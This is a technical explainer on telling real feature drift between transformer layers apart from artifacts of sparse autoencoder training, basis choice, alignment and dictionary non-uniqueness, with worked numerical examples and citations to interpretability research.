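# Telling real feature drift between transformer layers from artifacts of dictionary learning and basis choice

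## What feature drift is, and what can look like it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Each token (a word or a piece of one) enters as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer revises that vector. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as a word being a verb or a passage being in French, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and they call such a property a feature. The further the vector extends along the direction, the more strongly the model represents the feature. Feature drift occurs when the direction that represents a feature changes between layers of the same model.

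Reported changes in a feature's direction can be large. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) estimated concept directions from labelled examples and followed each one through the layers where the concept takes shape. The directions at the start and end of that range differed by about 73° on average. If the model itself produces that change, a detector built for one layer may fail at another. But researchers can only estimate a feature's direction, and two estimates can differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

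### A running sum

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Both blocks read the vector at a position and add their output back to it. This vector, usually called the residual stream, is therefore a running sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every block so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

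Because each block adds its output to a running sum, a component written by one block stays there until a later block writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space this way, but components persist by default. If layer 5 writes a feature along some direction, the feature should still lie along that direction at layer 20, because a skip connection carries the sum past every block in between. This persistence is called relay. If the feature points elsewhere at layer 20, some block cancelled the old component, some block added a new one, or the estimate of the feature's direction is wrong.

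### Sparse autoencoders

Most of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, describe it as the idea that an activation vector is a sum of a few features, each of which lies in its own linear subspace, usually a line. If a feature fills a plane instead, any single direction chosen to represent it is arbitrary. Features also far outnumber dimensions, and a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, explain that this arrangement, called superposition, is useful only while few features are active at once.

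To recover the directions, researchers fit a dictionary: a set of directions, usually more than there are dimensions, of which a few at a time add up to an activation. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. For an activation x, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

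x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, a unit of the dictionary that may or may not capture a feature of the model. A latent's row in W_enc is its encoder direction, by which it reads the activation. Its column in W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

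The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a chosen weight λ. It pushes most activations to zero, but it also makes the rest too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a feature is present with strength a, and a latent with activation z has exactly the right decoder direction, of length 1. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, below the true strength. Gao and colleagues avoid shrinkage with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and zeroes the others, so that the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

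Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder matrices together, which gives each latent a single direction for reading and writing. Gao and colleagues initialize the matrices as tied but train them separately. When features overlap, the trained encoder and decoder directions should differ. Suppose two features have directions 60° apart. To read the first without picking up any of the second, an encoder direction must be perpendicular to the second, which puts it 30° away from the first feature's direction. If the second feature then moves between layers, the best encoder direction for the first changes too, even though the first feature hasn't moved. Laptev and colleagues compare decoder directions across layers, which is a safer way to track where a feature lies.

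The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them. Its square is the fraction of one vector's squared length that lies along the other.

| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 64% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 9% |
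| 0 | 90° | 0% |

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This is a generous tolerance, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. A much lower cosine is enough to exceed chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, cosines between random directions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far beyond chance, even though about nine tenths of each vector's squared length is orthogonal to the other vector.

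### When are two features the same feature?

Anyone who claims that a feature drifted between layers needs a reason to treat a feature at one layer and a feature at another as the same feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two criteria for this.

One way to identify a feature across layers is by its direction. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted a single dictionary to the activations of all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model, arguing that each layer's output is the sum of everything the earlier layers added. Each dictionary element has the same direction at every layer, so by definition its direction can't drift. If a feature's direction did change between layers, it would appear as one element weakening while another strengthened. An element's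 meaning can still change, because different inputs can activate it at different layers. One of their elements responds at layer 0 to the word "left" in any of its senses, but by layer 4 its strongest activations are all on "left" as a form of "leave". Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, also identified features by direction when they trained a single SAE on all layers.

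The other criterion is the set of inputs that activate the feature. A crosscoder, the design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, has one shared list of latent activations for all layers and a separate decoder direction for each layer. A latent is either active on a token or not, once for the whole stack, and its decoder direction can differ at every layer. Under this criterion drift is something to measure, and in what they call preliminary work Lindsey and colleagues found a good deal of it. (In practice "the same inputs" may rest on less than it seems: Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, report that the activation of a standard crosscoder latent depends on only about two layers on average.)

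Identifying features by direction and identifying them by inputs can give different results even within a single layer, where drift is impossible. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, notes that latents from two SAEs on the same layer of an image model can have similar directions and still respond to different parts of an image. The choice of criterion also determines much of what a study can conclude about drift. A study that identifies features by direction cannot find drift, while one that identifies them by inputs will find it wherever something else reliably accompanies the feature.

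Other papers use "drift" differently. Lawson and colleagues measure "representation drift" as the cosine between whole activation vectors at adjacent layers, which doesn't separate individual features. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses "drift" for changes in a latent's activation during further training of a model.

### One feature that turned, or two features?

Suppose a feature has strength 1 along a unit direction d. A later MLP adds 0.75 along another unit direction u, perpendicular to d, whenever the feature is active. The residual stream now contains

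d + 0.75u

which has length √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25. Its cosine with d is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of 37°. Did the old feature drift, or did a second one join it?

Under the direction criterion, nothing drifted, because d is still present at strength 1 and u is new. Under the input criterion, a single feature is active on the same tokens at both layers, and its direction has rotated by 37°. The two layers might also build one feature together, with d alone being an incomplete version of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this case from mere persistence. All these descriptions give the same vector on every token, so the activations are not enough to tell which is right. Inputs on which u appears without d would help, as would a later block that reads one but not the other. Testing whether the MLP needs d to write u requires an intervention.

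Real models may behave like this example, since Lindsey and colleagues suspect that MLPs pass on many features along a different axis without changing their content.

An SAE at the later layer will still represent the vector with either one latent or two. With one latent along the combined direction, it reconstructs the vector at an activation of 1.25. With separate latents for d and u, it needs activations of 1 and 0.75, a total of 1.75. The L1 penalty grows with total activation and TopK limits the number of active latents, so both favour the single latent. The dictionary then shows a rotated feature whether or not the rest of the model uses d and u separately. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studied an SAE with a single latent and two features, one of which occurs only with the other. Loss was lowest when the latent pointed between the direction of the feature that can occur alone and the sum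 of both. If u accompanies d only some of the time in the example, the same result would give the latent a cosine with d between 0.8 and 1, and its direction would not match the activation on any input.

A different change in the model could also produce a cosine of 0.8. If the MLP had written −0.2d + 0.6u, the result would be 0.8d + 0.6u, which points the same way as in the first case but has length 1. The block would have cancelled part of the old component, so the feature would have rotated in the strict sense. Only length distinguishes the two cases, and cosine does not depend on length. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the length of the whole residual stream in small 12-layer models. It grew by a factor of 1.74 over the last layers, which rotation cannot cause. This is part of the paper's evidence that the model adds its answer late rather than turning earlier content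 into it. Length is harder to interpret for single features, because the residual stream grows with depth in any case, as Lawson and colleagues confirmed, and Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations before training a crosscoder.

These additions accumulate. If one more MLP adds 0.75 along a third perpendicular direction, the cosine with d drops to 0.69, just under the 0.7 threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues use to count a match. A matching procedure with that threshold would record that the feature had vanished, even though d was present at full strength throughout.

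### What can produce a low cosine

The example takes the directions as given. With estimated directions, a low cosine between two layers has at least these possible sources:

- The model may really represent the feature along a new direction, because some block cancelled the old component or added to it.
- SAEs that differ only in the random seed of their starting weights learn different dictionaries from the same layer, and Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30% of latents in common across seeds for a large SAE on an MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B.
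- One dictionary may split a general feature into several narrower latents, or let a specific latent absorb part of its direction, so that the comparison sets a whole feature against a fragment.
- Shrinkage takes the same λ/2 from every active latent and so a larger share from the weak ones, which tilts a direction rebuilt from several latents toward the strongest, by an amount that depends on the scale of the layer.
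- The coordinates may be at fault, in that all directions turn together from one layer to the next and the feature keeps its place among the others.
- A later block may compute a new feature that is active on nearly the same inputs, as a feature for words of uniqueness in general would overlap with one for the word "special", and the comparison may pick up this lookalike.

A change of coordinates differs from the other artifacts because a rotation shared by all features is a real property of the model. Oskin measured a rotation of about 29° per layer, enough to lower the cosine between each concept's directions in adjacent layers to 0.87. A rotation fitted only to general activations, not to the concepts, predicted the concepts' next positions with an R² of 0.93, against 0.76 for assuming no movement. The result comes from a single author's work on models of 125 million parameters, so the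 figure may not carry over to large ones. Where such a rotation exists, though, a low cosine between layers is weak evidence that any particular feature has drifted. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) deals with this by comparing steering directions (vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour) only within a layer, where the shared rotation cancels.

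Artifacts can hide drift as well as imitate it. Suppose the example's later layer has an SAE with separate latents for d and u and an L1 weight of 0.5. Shrinkage takes 0.25 from each, so the reconstruction becomes 0.75d + 0.5u. Its cosine with d is 0.83 instead of the true 0.80, which understates the drift slightly. The random seed can cause a much larger error, so a cosine of 0.8 between layers is hard to interpret without comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. If their directions for the feature also have a cosine of only 0.8, the 37° angle between layers may not reflect any drift.

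## What coordinates and sparse coding leave undetermined

The choice of dictionary is a serious problem when comparing features between layers, because more than one dictionary can explain the same activations. The choice of axes is mostly not a problem within a single model. It could be one if nothing in the model fixed the axes of the residual stream, since a cosine is computed from coordinates that depend on them, and its value might then not be fixed either.

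### Rotating the whole residual stream

Many language models normalize the residual stream before each block reads it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector h by its length (up to a constant). *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, describes the symmetry that results. Attention blocks and MLPs both begin with a linear map, W_in, and end with another, W_out, so each block updates the stream as

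h′ = h + W_out f(W_in h/‖h‖)

where f stands for everything in between. Now take any rotation Q, meaning a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles (reflections count too). Replace h by Qh, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. Since ‖Qh‖ = ‖h‖ and QᵀQ is the identity, f receives the same input as before, and the update becomes

Qh + Q W_out f(W_in QᵀQh/‖h‖) = Qh′

The output is the old output rotated by Q. The same step works for every later block, and at the end the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token) absorbs Qᵀ, which cancels the rotation. The rotated model makes the same predictions as the original on every input, although its internal vectors are all rotated by Q.

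The skip connection forces every layer to share the same Q. Suppose we rotate layer 5 by Q and layer 6 by a different rotation S. The block between them can write its output in the new axes, but the skip connection still delivers Qh where the next layer needs Sh. Correcting this takes an extra matrix, SQᵀ, on the skip path, and a standard transformer has no matrix there.

This settles the question for comparisons between layers. If a feature has direction a at layer 5 and b at layer 20, the rotated model has Qa and Qb, and

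(Qa)·(Qb) = a·b

The cosine between two layers of one model is the same whichever rotation the model ended up with, so the arbitrariness of the axes can't explain a low cosine. It also can't explain the turn of about 29° per layer that Oskin measured. The model's blocks must produce that turn by writing to the residual stream.

RMSNorm complicates this argument because it usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which makes it depend on the choice of axes. The argument still holds if we first multiply the gains into W_in. Training may also favour some axes over others. Oskin cites work that attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) instead designed a training algorithm around rotations, and they report better performance when layers share a rotation. None of this affects the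 cosines of a finished model.

### Separately trained models

Two models trained from different starting weights have no skip connection between them, so their axes need not line up. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, each trained from a different seed. An SAE trained on one copy did badly on the others, and from the end of the third layer onward its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the mean activation. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a rotation between each pair of copies. With the rotation applied first, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

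The fitted rotations also looked random. For a rotation R in d dimensions, with I the identity matrix,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

where tr R, the sum of the diagonal entries, is near zero for a random rotation. With d = 512 the expected distance is √1024 = 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations.

This account is hard to reconcile with McCann's finding that, before any rotation, the decoder directions of SAEs from different copies already matched with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders line up while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But rotating the activations should rotate the decoder directions too. If the frames differed by a random rotation, the best match for a direction among 4,096 latents would have a cosine of only about 0.16. SAEs that started from the same initial weights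 might match as closely as McCann reports if training barely moved their decoders, but that is a guess. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that the rotations are fully random deserves some caution.

Oskin found the same freedom without using SAEs. He aligned two models from different seeds by their unembeddings, then compared the directions of their concepts. The directions were 89.7° apart on average, about what random orientations would give, whereas repeating the measurement within one model gave differences of about 20°. Models also adopted a randomly drawn basis when trained to do so, and their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly from 19.1 to 19.5.

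Models with different designs can agree up to a rotation too. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) assigned each word the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on some words and used it to carry over the directions of others. Adding these directions to the second model's activations steered it 92% as well as directions carried over by an unrestricted linear map. This is closer agreement than theory guarantees, since according to earlier results they cite, ordinary next-token training determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can distort angles.

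Comparing different models requires an alignment step, unlike comparing layers of one model. Checkpoints from a single training run also need alignment, as separate models do. McCann trained an SAE on layer 3 of a Pythia-70m checkpoint from step 3,000 and applied it to the checkpoint from step 143,000. The SAE did worse than guessing the mean until a fitted rotation raised the explained variance to 73%.

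### What does change a cosine within one model

Rotations are harmless because they preserve angles, but stretching one axis more than another can change them. The same two vectors can therefore look nearly identical or nearly unrelated, depending on the units of one axis. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.2 gives (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), which have a cosine of 0.98. Multiplying it by 5 instead lowers the cosine to 0.20.

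Choosing these units amounts to choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Murphy and Brostow work out what stays fixed if this choice is completely free. A single layer's activations, considered in isolation, can be transformed by any invertible matrix M, provided that the later blocks undo it. A direction added to the activations is multiplied by M, while a direction that reads them is multiplied by the inverse transpose of M, so its readings don't change. Only the product of a reading direction and an added direction stays fixed.

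For an SAE, this means that a change of coordinates can raise decoder cosines and lower encoder cosines without changing the model. Suppose that two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and two others have encoder directions with the same coordinates. Shrinking the second axis to 0.2 of its size raises the decoder cosine to 0.98. The encoders have to multiply that coordinate by 5 to compensate, so their cosine drops to 0.20.

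In a complete transformer, the skip connections and RMSNorm remove most of this freedom. RMSNorm divides each vector by its ordinary length, so a matrix that stretched some axes would change what the model computes. This is a good reason to use the ordinary dot product between layers, although it doesn't show that later blocks treat all axes alike. However, according to Oskin's summary, Park, Choe and Veitch find that the geometry of linear concepts is well defined only under a particular "causal" inner product.

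Whichever inner product is chosen, it should be the same at both layers. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, breaks this rule. It rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and because activations vary differently at each layer, each layer gets its own inner product. Suppose a feature lies along (1, 1) at two layers. At the earlier layer both coordinates vary equally, while at the later one the second coordinate varies five times as much. Whitening leaves the earlier direction at (1, 1) but turns the later one into (1, 0.2), creating a 34° angle between directions that were originally identical. Normalization gains cause the same problem if a researcher collects activations after the gains are applied, since each block has its own gains. Dividing each direction by its block's gains before comparing them removes the problem.

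A few dominant coordinates can hide real differences. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) have a cosine of 0.96, even though they disagree in every coordinate but the largest. Extreme values also affect comparisons of real models. Murphy and Brostow scored how similarly pairs of models arrange the same words, from 0 for unrelated arrangements to 1 for matching ones. Clipping values beyond the 95th percentile raised the score for activations from 0.76 to 0.88.

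A mean shared by all activations has a similar effect. Suppose the mean m has length 3, and two features add vectors a and b of length 1, perpendicular to m and to each other. The cosine between m + a and m + b is then 9/10. If we compare average activations without subtracting m, the two perpendicular features look almost the same.

Multiplying a whole vector by a constant leaves its cosines unchanged, but the same update turns a longer vector less. A perpendicular update of length 1 lowers the cosine between the old and new vectors to 0.71 if the old vector has length 1, but only to 0.98 if it has length 5. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, activations grow with depth and whole activation vectors at successive layers become more closely aligned. Growth alone could produce that alignment, which is therefore weak evidence that individual features become more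 stable in later layers.

Researchers can also avoid some of these problems by measuring every layer against one fixed direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses, at every layer, the direction of the token that the model finally predicts, so a change in the component along it reflects the model and not a moving reference. The paper's next component is measured along the directions in which prompts differ most at the layer under study, so a change in it between layers could come from the change of basis.

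### Splitting a layer's effect into a turn and a remainder

Several studies estimate how much of the change between layers is a rotation common to everything in the stream, usually with an orthogonal Procrustes fit. Let X and Y hold the activations of the same tokens at two layers, one token per row, with the means subtracted. The fit finds the rotation R that minimizes ‖XR − Y‖. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the exact solution is R = UVᵀ. The difference Y − XR is the non-rigid remainder.

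Oskin, Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) applied this split to every layer transition in six instruction-tuned models and found that the non-rigid part peaks at the last transition. They also warn that the size of their rotations may not reflect anything learned, because unrelated rotations in d dimensions differ by about √(2d). Oskin checked his own result against this scale. In 768 dimensions, a uniform rotation of 29° is 13.9 from no rotation, while unrelated rotations are about 39 apart.

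Rotation accounts for much less in his split of whole activation vectors. Between layers 8 and 11 of his 12-layer models, the best rotation accounted for 38% of the change, and 64% of the later state was new content (the two measures needn't add up to 100%). Between layers 1 and 6, the figures were 33% and 81%. These results are compatible with the shared turn, which predicted the movement of concept directions over a single layer with an R² of 0.93, because they concern the full vectors of tokens over several layers. A layer can turn the set of concept directions almost rigidly while adding a lot of new content to each token.

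The shared turn doesn't require any old content to disappear, either. Oskin approximates what a layer writes by a linear function Ah, so the layer maps h to (I + A)h. Take two dimensions and let

A = [0, −0.55; 0.55, 0]

This layer maps (1, 0) to (1, 0.55), a turn of 29°. It turns every other direction in the plane by the same angle and makes each vector about 14% longer. The original vector is still present at full strength, because the layer only added a perpendicular vector to it. This is the same problem as with d + 0.75u, but it now affects every feature at once. A Procrustes fit measures the turn but doesn't show whether the model replaced the old directions or added to them.

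If A were symmetric, it would stretch the stream without turning it as a whole. In Oskin's models, A was almost as far from symmetric as a random matrix. The norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of its antisymmetric part was about 68% of the norm of A, compared with 71% for a random matrix. The turn may therefore arise simply because nothing constrains the layers to be symmetric.

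In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of each layer in three larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in a layer's incoming vector alters the outgoing one. About 98% of its eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each of which corresponds to a plane that the layer rotates as well as stretches. About 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of that size would also be complex, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

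Their comparison across depth is more informative. They measured the overlap between the directions that a layer amplifies most and the directions in which the amplified signal comes out. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The skip connection accounts for most of this rise, since the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer when its contribution was subtracted. Training lowered the overlap in OLMo's middle layers from 0.95 to 0.65.

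Llama's early layers stretch some directions about a million times as much as others, so a rotation would be a poor model of them, even though Fernando and Guitchounts call them near-pure rotators. The Jacobian is also a poor way to predict where a feature will go. In Oskin's models, the average Jacobian and the best linear predictor of a layer's output had a cosine of only 0.44. The product of all of Llama's layer Jacobians has an effective rank of 6.7 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If a researcher used it to carry early features forward, most would end up along the same few directions, and unrelated features would seem to match.

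### How alignment can remove real drift

Undoing a shared rotation between layers before comparing features discards part of what a study of drift sets out to measure. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), which studies how models solve logic problems, fits a rotation from each layer's activations to those of a target layer. It assumes that the steps of the deduction are nonlinear and that rotations only make the activations easier for the model to use. This approach may be reasonable for finding the layer at which a conclusion appears.

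Suppose every feature turns by 29° between two layers. A detector built at the first layer and used unchanged at the second picks up only 87% of the feature's strength, and it may also pick up other features that have turned toward it. This drift is real, but after a Procrustes fit every feature has a cosine of 1 with its earlier self, so the results no longer show it.

Fitting the rotation to the features under test is even worse. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 free parameters. For any two sets of 100 perpendicular directions, one from each layer, some rotation maps the first set exactly onto the second, however the researcher pairs them. The cosines would all be 1 even if every pair were wrong. An unrestricted linear map can match even more sets, because the directions only have to be linearly independent.

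Oskin avoided this by fitting his rotation to about 250,000 token vectors and never to the concept directions. Murphy and Brostow tested theirs on words left out of the fit. These precautions keep the fitting procedure from guaranteeing a perfect score, but the fitted rotation still absorbs any movement that most features share.

A study of drift should therefore report the cosine both before and after alignment. The raw cosine shows how well a direction from one layer would work at another, and the aligned cosine shows whether the feature moved relative to the others. If a feature has a raw cosine of 0.70 and an aligned cosine of 0.98, it turned with the other features. If both are 0.70, either the feature moved relative to the others or its direction was estimated inaccurately.

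### When a dictionary is unique

All of this assumes that the directions are correct. Apart from the bias, an SAE models an activation as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the decoder directions and z has at most k nonzero entries. Reordering the latents changes nothing of substance, and neither does doubling a column of D and halving its activations. If these are the only kinds of change possible, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. Without the limit of k nonzero entries, a dictionary with more columns than dimensions could never be unique in this sense, so any uniqueness has to come from sparsity.

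For a known dictionary D, whether each activation has only one sparse code depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the spark is greater than 2k, z and z′ must be equal.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so researchers often turn to mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. Suppose n columns of length 1 are linearly dependent, so that some weighted sum of them is zero, and let c be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the dot product of the sum with that column gives |c| ≤ (n − 1)μ|c|, which requires (n − 1)μ ≥ 1. So if (n − 1)μ < 1, any n columns are independent. For unique codes this must hold for n = 2k, which gives

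μ(2k − 1) < 1

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states a weaker condition, with k − 1 in place of 2k − 1. That can't be enough, because for k = 1 it would allow a dictionary with two identical latents, and no data could show which of them was active.

Real SAEs are far from meeting the coherence condition. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on activations with 768 dimensions. With k = 40, the condition requires μ to be below 1/79, or 0.013. No dictionary of that size can meet it, because 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033. Nelson and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, whose absolute cosine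 is close to 1. These pairs arise because most SAEs don't allow negative activations, so a direction and its opposite need separate latents.

Codes can still be unique when this condition fails, since coherence describes only the worst pair. A random dictionary of this size almost surely has a spark of 769, far above the required 80. But the spark argument assumes exact reconstruction. Two latents with a cosine of 0.99 satisfy it because they are linearly independent, even though swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction of a feature of strength 1 by a squared distance of only 0.02. The standard TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1. With that much error, it is hard to tell from the data which of the two latents is correct.

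### What the identifiability theorems require

A real SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, which is harder. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning, which proves that some set of sparse codes is rich enough to determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries both have unique k-sparse codes, and both exactly reproduce the data generated from that set using such codes, they are the same up to order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs can meet these requirements because TopK enforces sparsity, training reduces the reconstruction error, and the codes are guaranteed to be unique if the encoder recovers every sparse code from its reconstruction.

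For a dictionary of K latents, the theorem uses k × C(K, k)² codes, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of K. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, that is more than 10¹⁹⁴ codes, which no real dataset could supply. Far fewer can be enough. Song and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 16 true features, 8 dimensions and k = 3, for which the formula gives 940,800 codes. With only 50,000 samples, their TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. But the data in this test were exactly sparse, and the TopK SAEs had the right number of latents and the right k. Nobody knows the right values for a language model, or whether its activations are exactly sparse in any dictionary.

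Nelson and colleagues replace exact reconstruction with a small error. Their theorem needs a dictionary that roughly preserves lengths, so that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. Checking this for every set of latents would be hopeless, so they require it only for sets formed by combining the latents active on two inputs from the data. They also assume that latents occur in varied enough combinations, with no two always active together. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign, and the differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

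They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with the same decoder directions and still activate different latents on some inputs. A stable direction therefore doesn't guarantee a stable set of activating inputs, which matters for anyone who identifies features by those inputs. Nelson and colleagues found something similar across seeds on Pythia-160M. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active latents (their intersection divided by their union) was only 0.40.

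They then tried to build an SAE that satisfies the theorem. It allows negative activations, penalizes dictionaries that distort lengths, and has a more powerful encoder. On synthetic data drawn from random directions, two training runs agreed almost perfectly, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the SAEs they tested (0.148), but its overlap was 0.38, slightly worse than the standard SAE's. They attribute the low overlap to difficulties in optimization. It's also possible that an error of 0.148 is too far from zero for the theorem to guarantee much agreement.

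Wang and colleagues address a narrower ambiguity, the order of the latents. They train an SAE so that more common features come first and prove that this fixes the order, provided the spark condition already makes the dictionary otherwise unique. A fixed order could make it easier to match latents between dictionaries, but it doesn't help when the directions themselves are ambiguous.

### Two features that always fire together

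The assumption that no two latents always occur together is essential. Consider d and u again, two perpendicular features of length 1, and suppose that u is always present at 0.75 times the strength of d. Leaving other features aside, the activation on any input is

s(d + 0.75u)

where s is the strength of d on that input. Now define two other directions of length 1, p = (d + u)/√2 and q = (d − u)/√2. Because

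0.875(d + u) + 0.125(d − u) = d + 0.75u

a model that represents features along p and q, at strengths of about 1.24s and 0.18s, has exactly the same activations on every input. So does a model with a single feature along d + 0.75u. Any method that sees only activations receives identical data in all three cases and can't tell them apart. More data, a larger dictionary or better training makes no difference, which proves the point.

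An SAE's L1 penalty still favours the single latent over d and u, as before, and also over p and q, whose activations add up to 1.41s, compared with 1.25s for the single latent. This preference comes from the penalty, not from the data. SAEs trained with different seeds may all learn the same latent. Their agreement would show that the method is consistent, but not whether the model uses one feature or two.

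The strengths need not stay in proportion for the problem to remain. Suppose the activation is ad + bu, where a and b vary separately but are both always positive. The data then determine the plane that contains d and u, but sparsity doesn't determine the directions within it. Take p = d − 0.1u and q = u − 0.1d. Then

ad + bu = [(a + 0.1b)/0.99] p + [(b + 0.1a)/0.99] q

Both new strengths are positive, so each description uses two active latents on every input. Some methods could choose between the descriptions by assuming, say, that a and b are statistically independent, but the result would be only as reliable as that assumption.

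If d sometimes occurs without u, the data can in principle be used to separate them, but an SAE with an L1 penalty may still fail to do so. The exact solution with the lowest L1 penalty has one latent along d, for the inputs where d is alone, and another along d + 0.75u, with none along u. A researcher looking for the successor of d from an earlier layer would then find two candidates, one with a cosine of 1 and the other with a cosine of 0.8. The feature would appear to have drifted only if the researcher chose the second.

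Adding activations from the earlier layer doesn't help when d and u always occur together. The activations are d at the first layer and d + 0.75u at the second whether one feature changed direction or a second feature appeared alongside it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from the model's weights or from an intervention.

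## Retraining with a different random seed

If researchers train two SAEs on the same layer of the same model and change only the random starting weights, any difference between the two dictionaries comes from SAE training rather than feature drift. The replication level is the cosine between the two SAEs' estimates of the same direction. A cosine between layers is evidence of drift only if it is lower than this level.

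### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no meaningful order, so researchers have to pair latents from two SAEs before comparing them. Best-match comparison pairs each latent with the latent in the other dictionary that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so several latents may share a partner. One-to-one comparison uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity in which each latent appears only once.

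The two methods can produce different matches. Suppose latent a₁ has a cosine of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.6 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.8 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Best-match comparison pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. It therefore gives a₁ a match with a cosine of 0.6, even though a₁ has a cosine of 0.9 with b₁.

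Such cases seem rare in practice. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of common latents with either method, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Best-match comparison also takes much less time and memory. In an earlier blog post on the same work, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported that the Hungarian algorithm took 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory for dictionaries of 131,000 latents.

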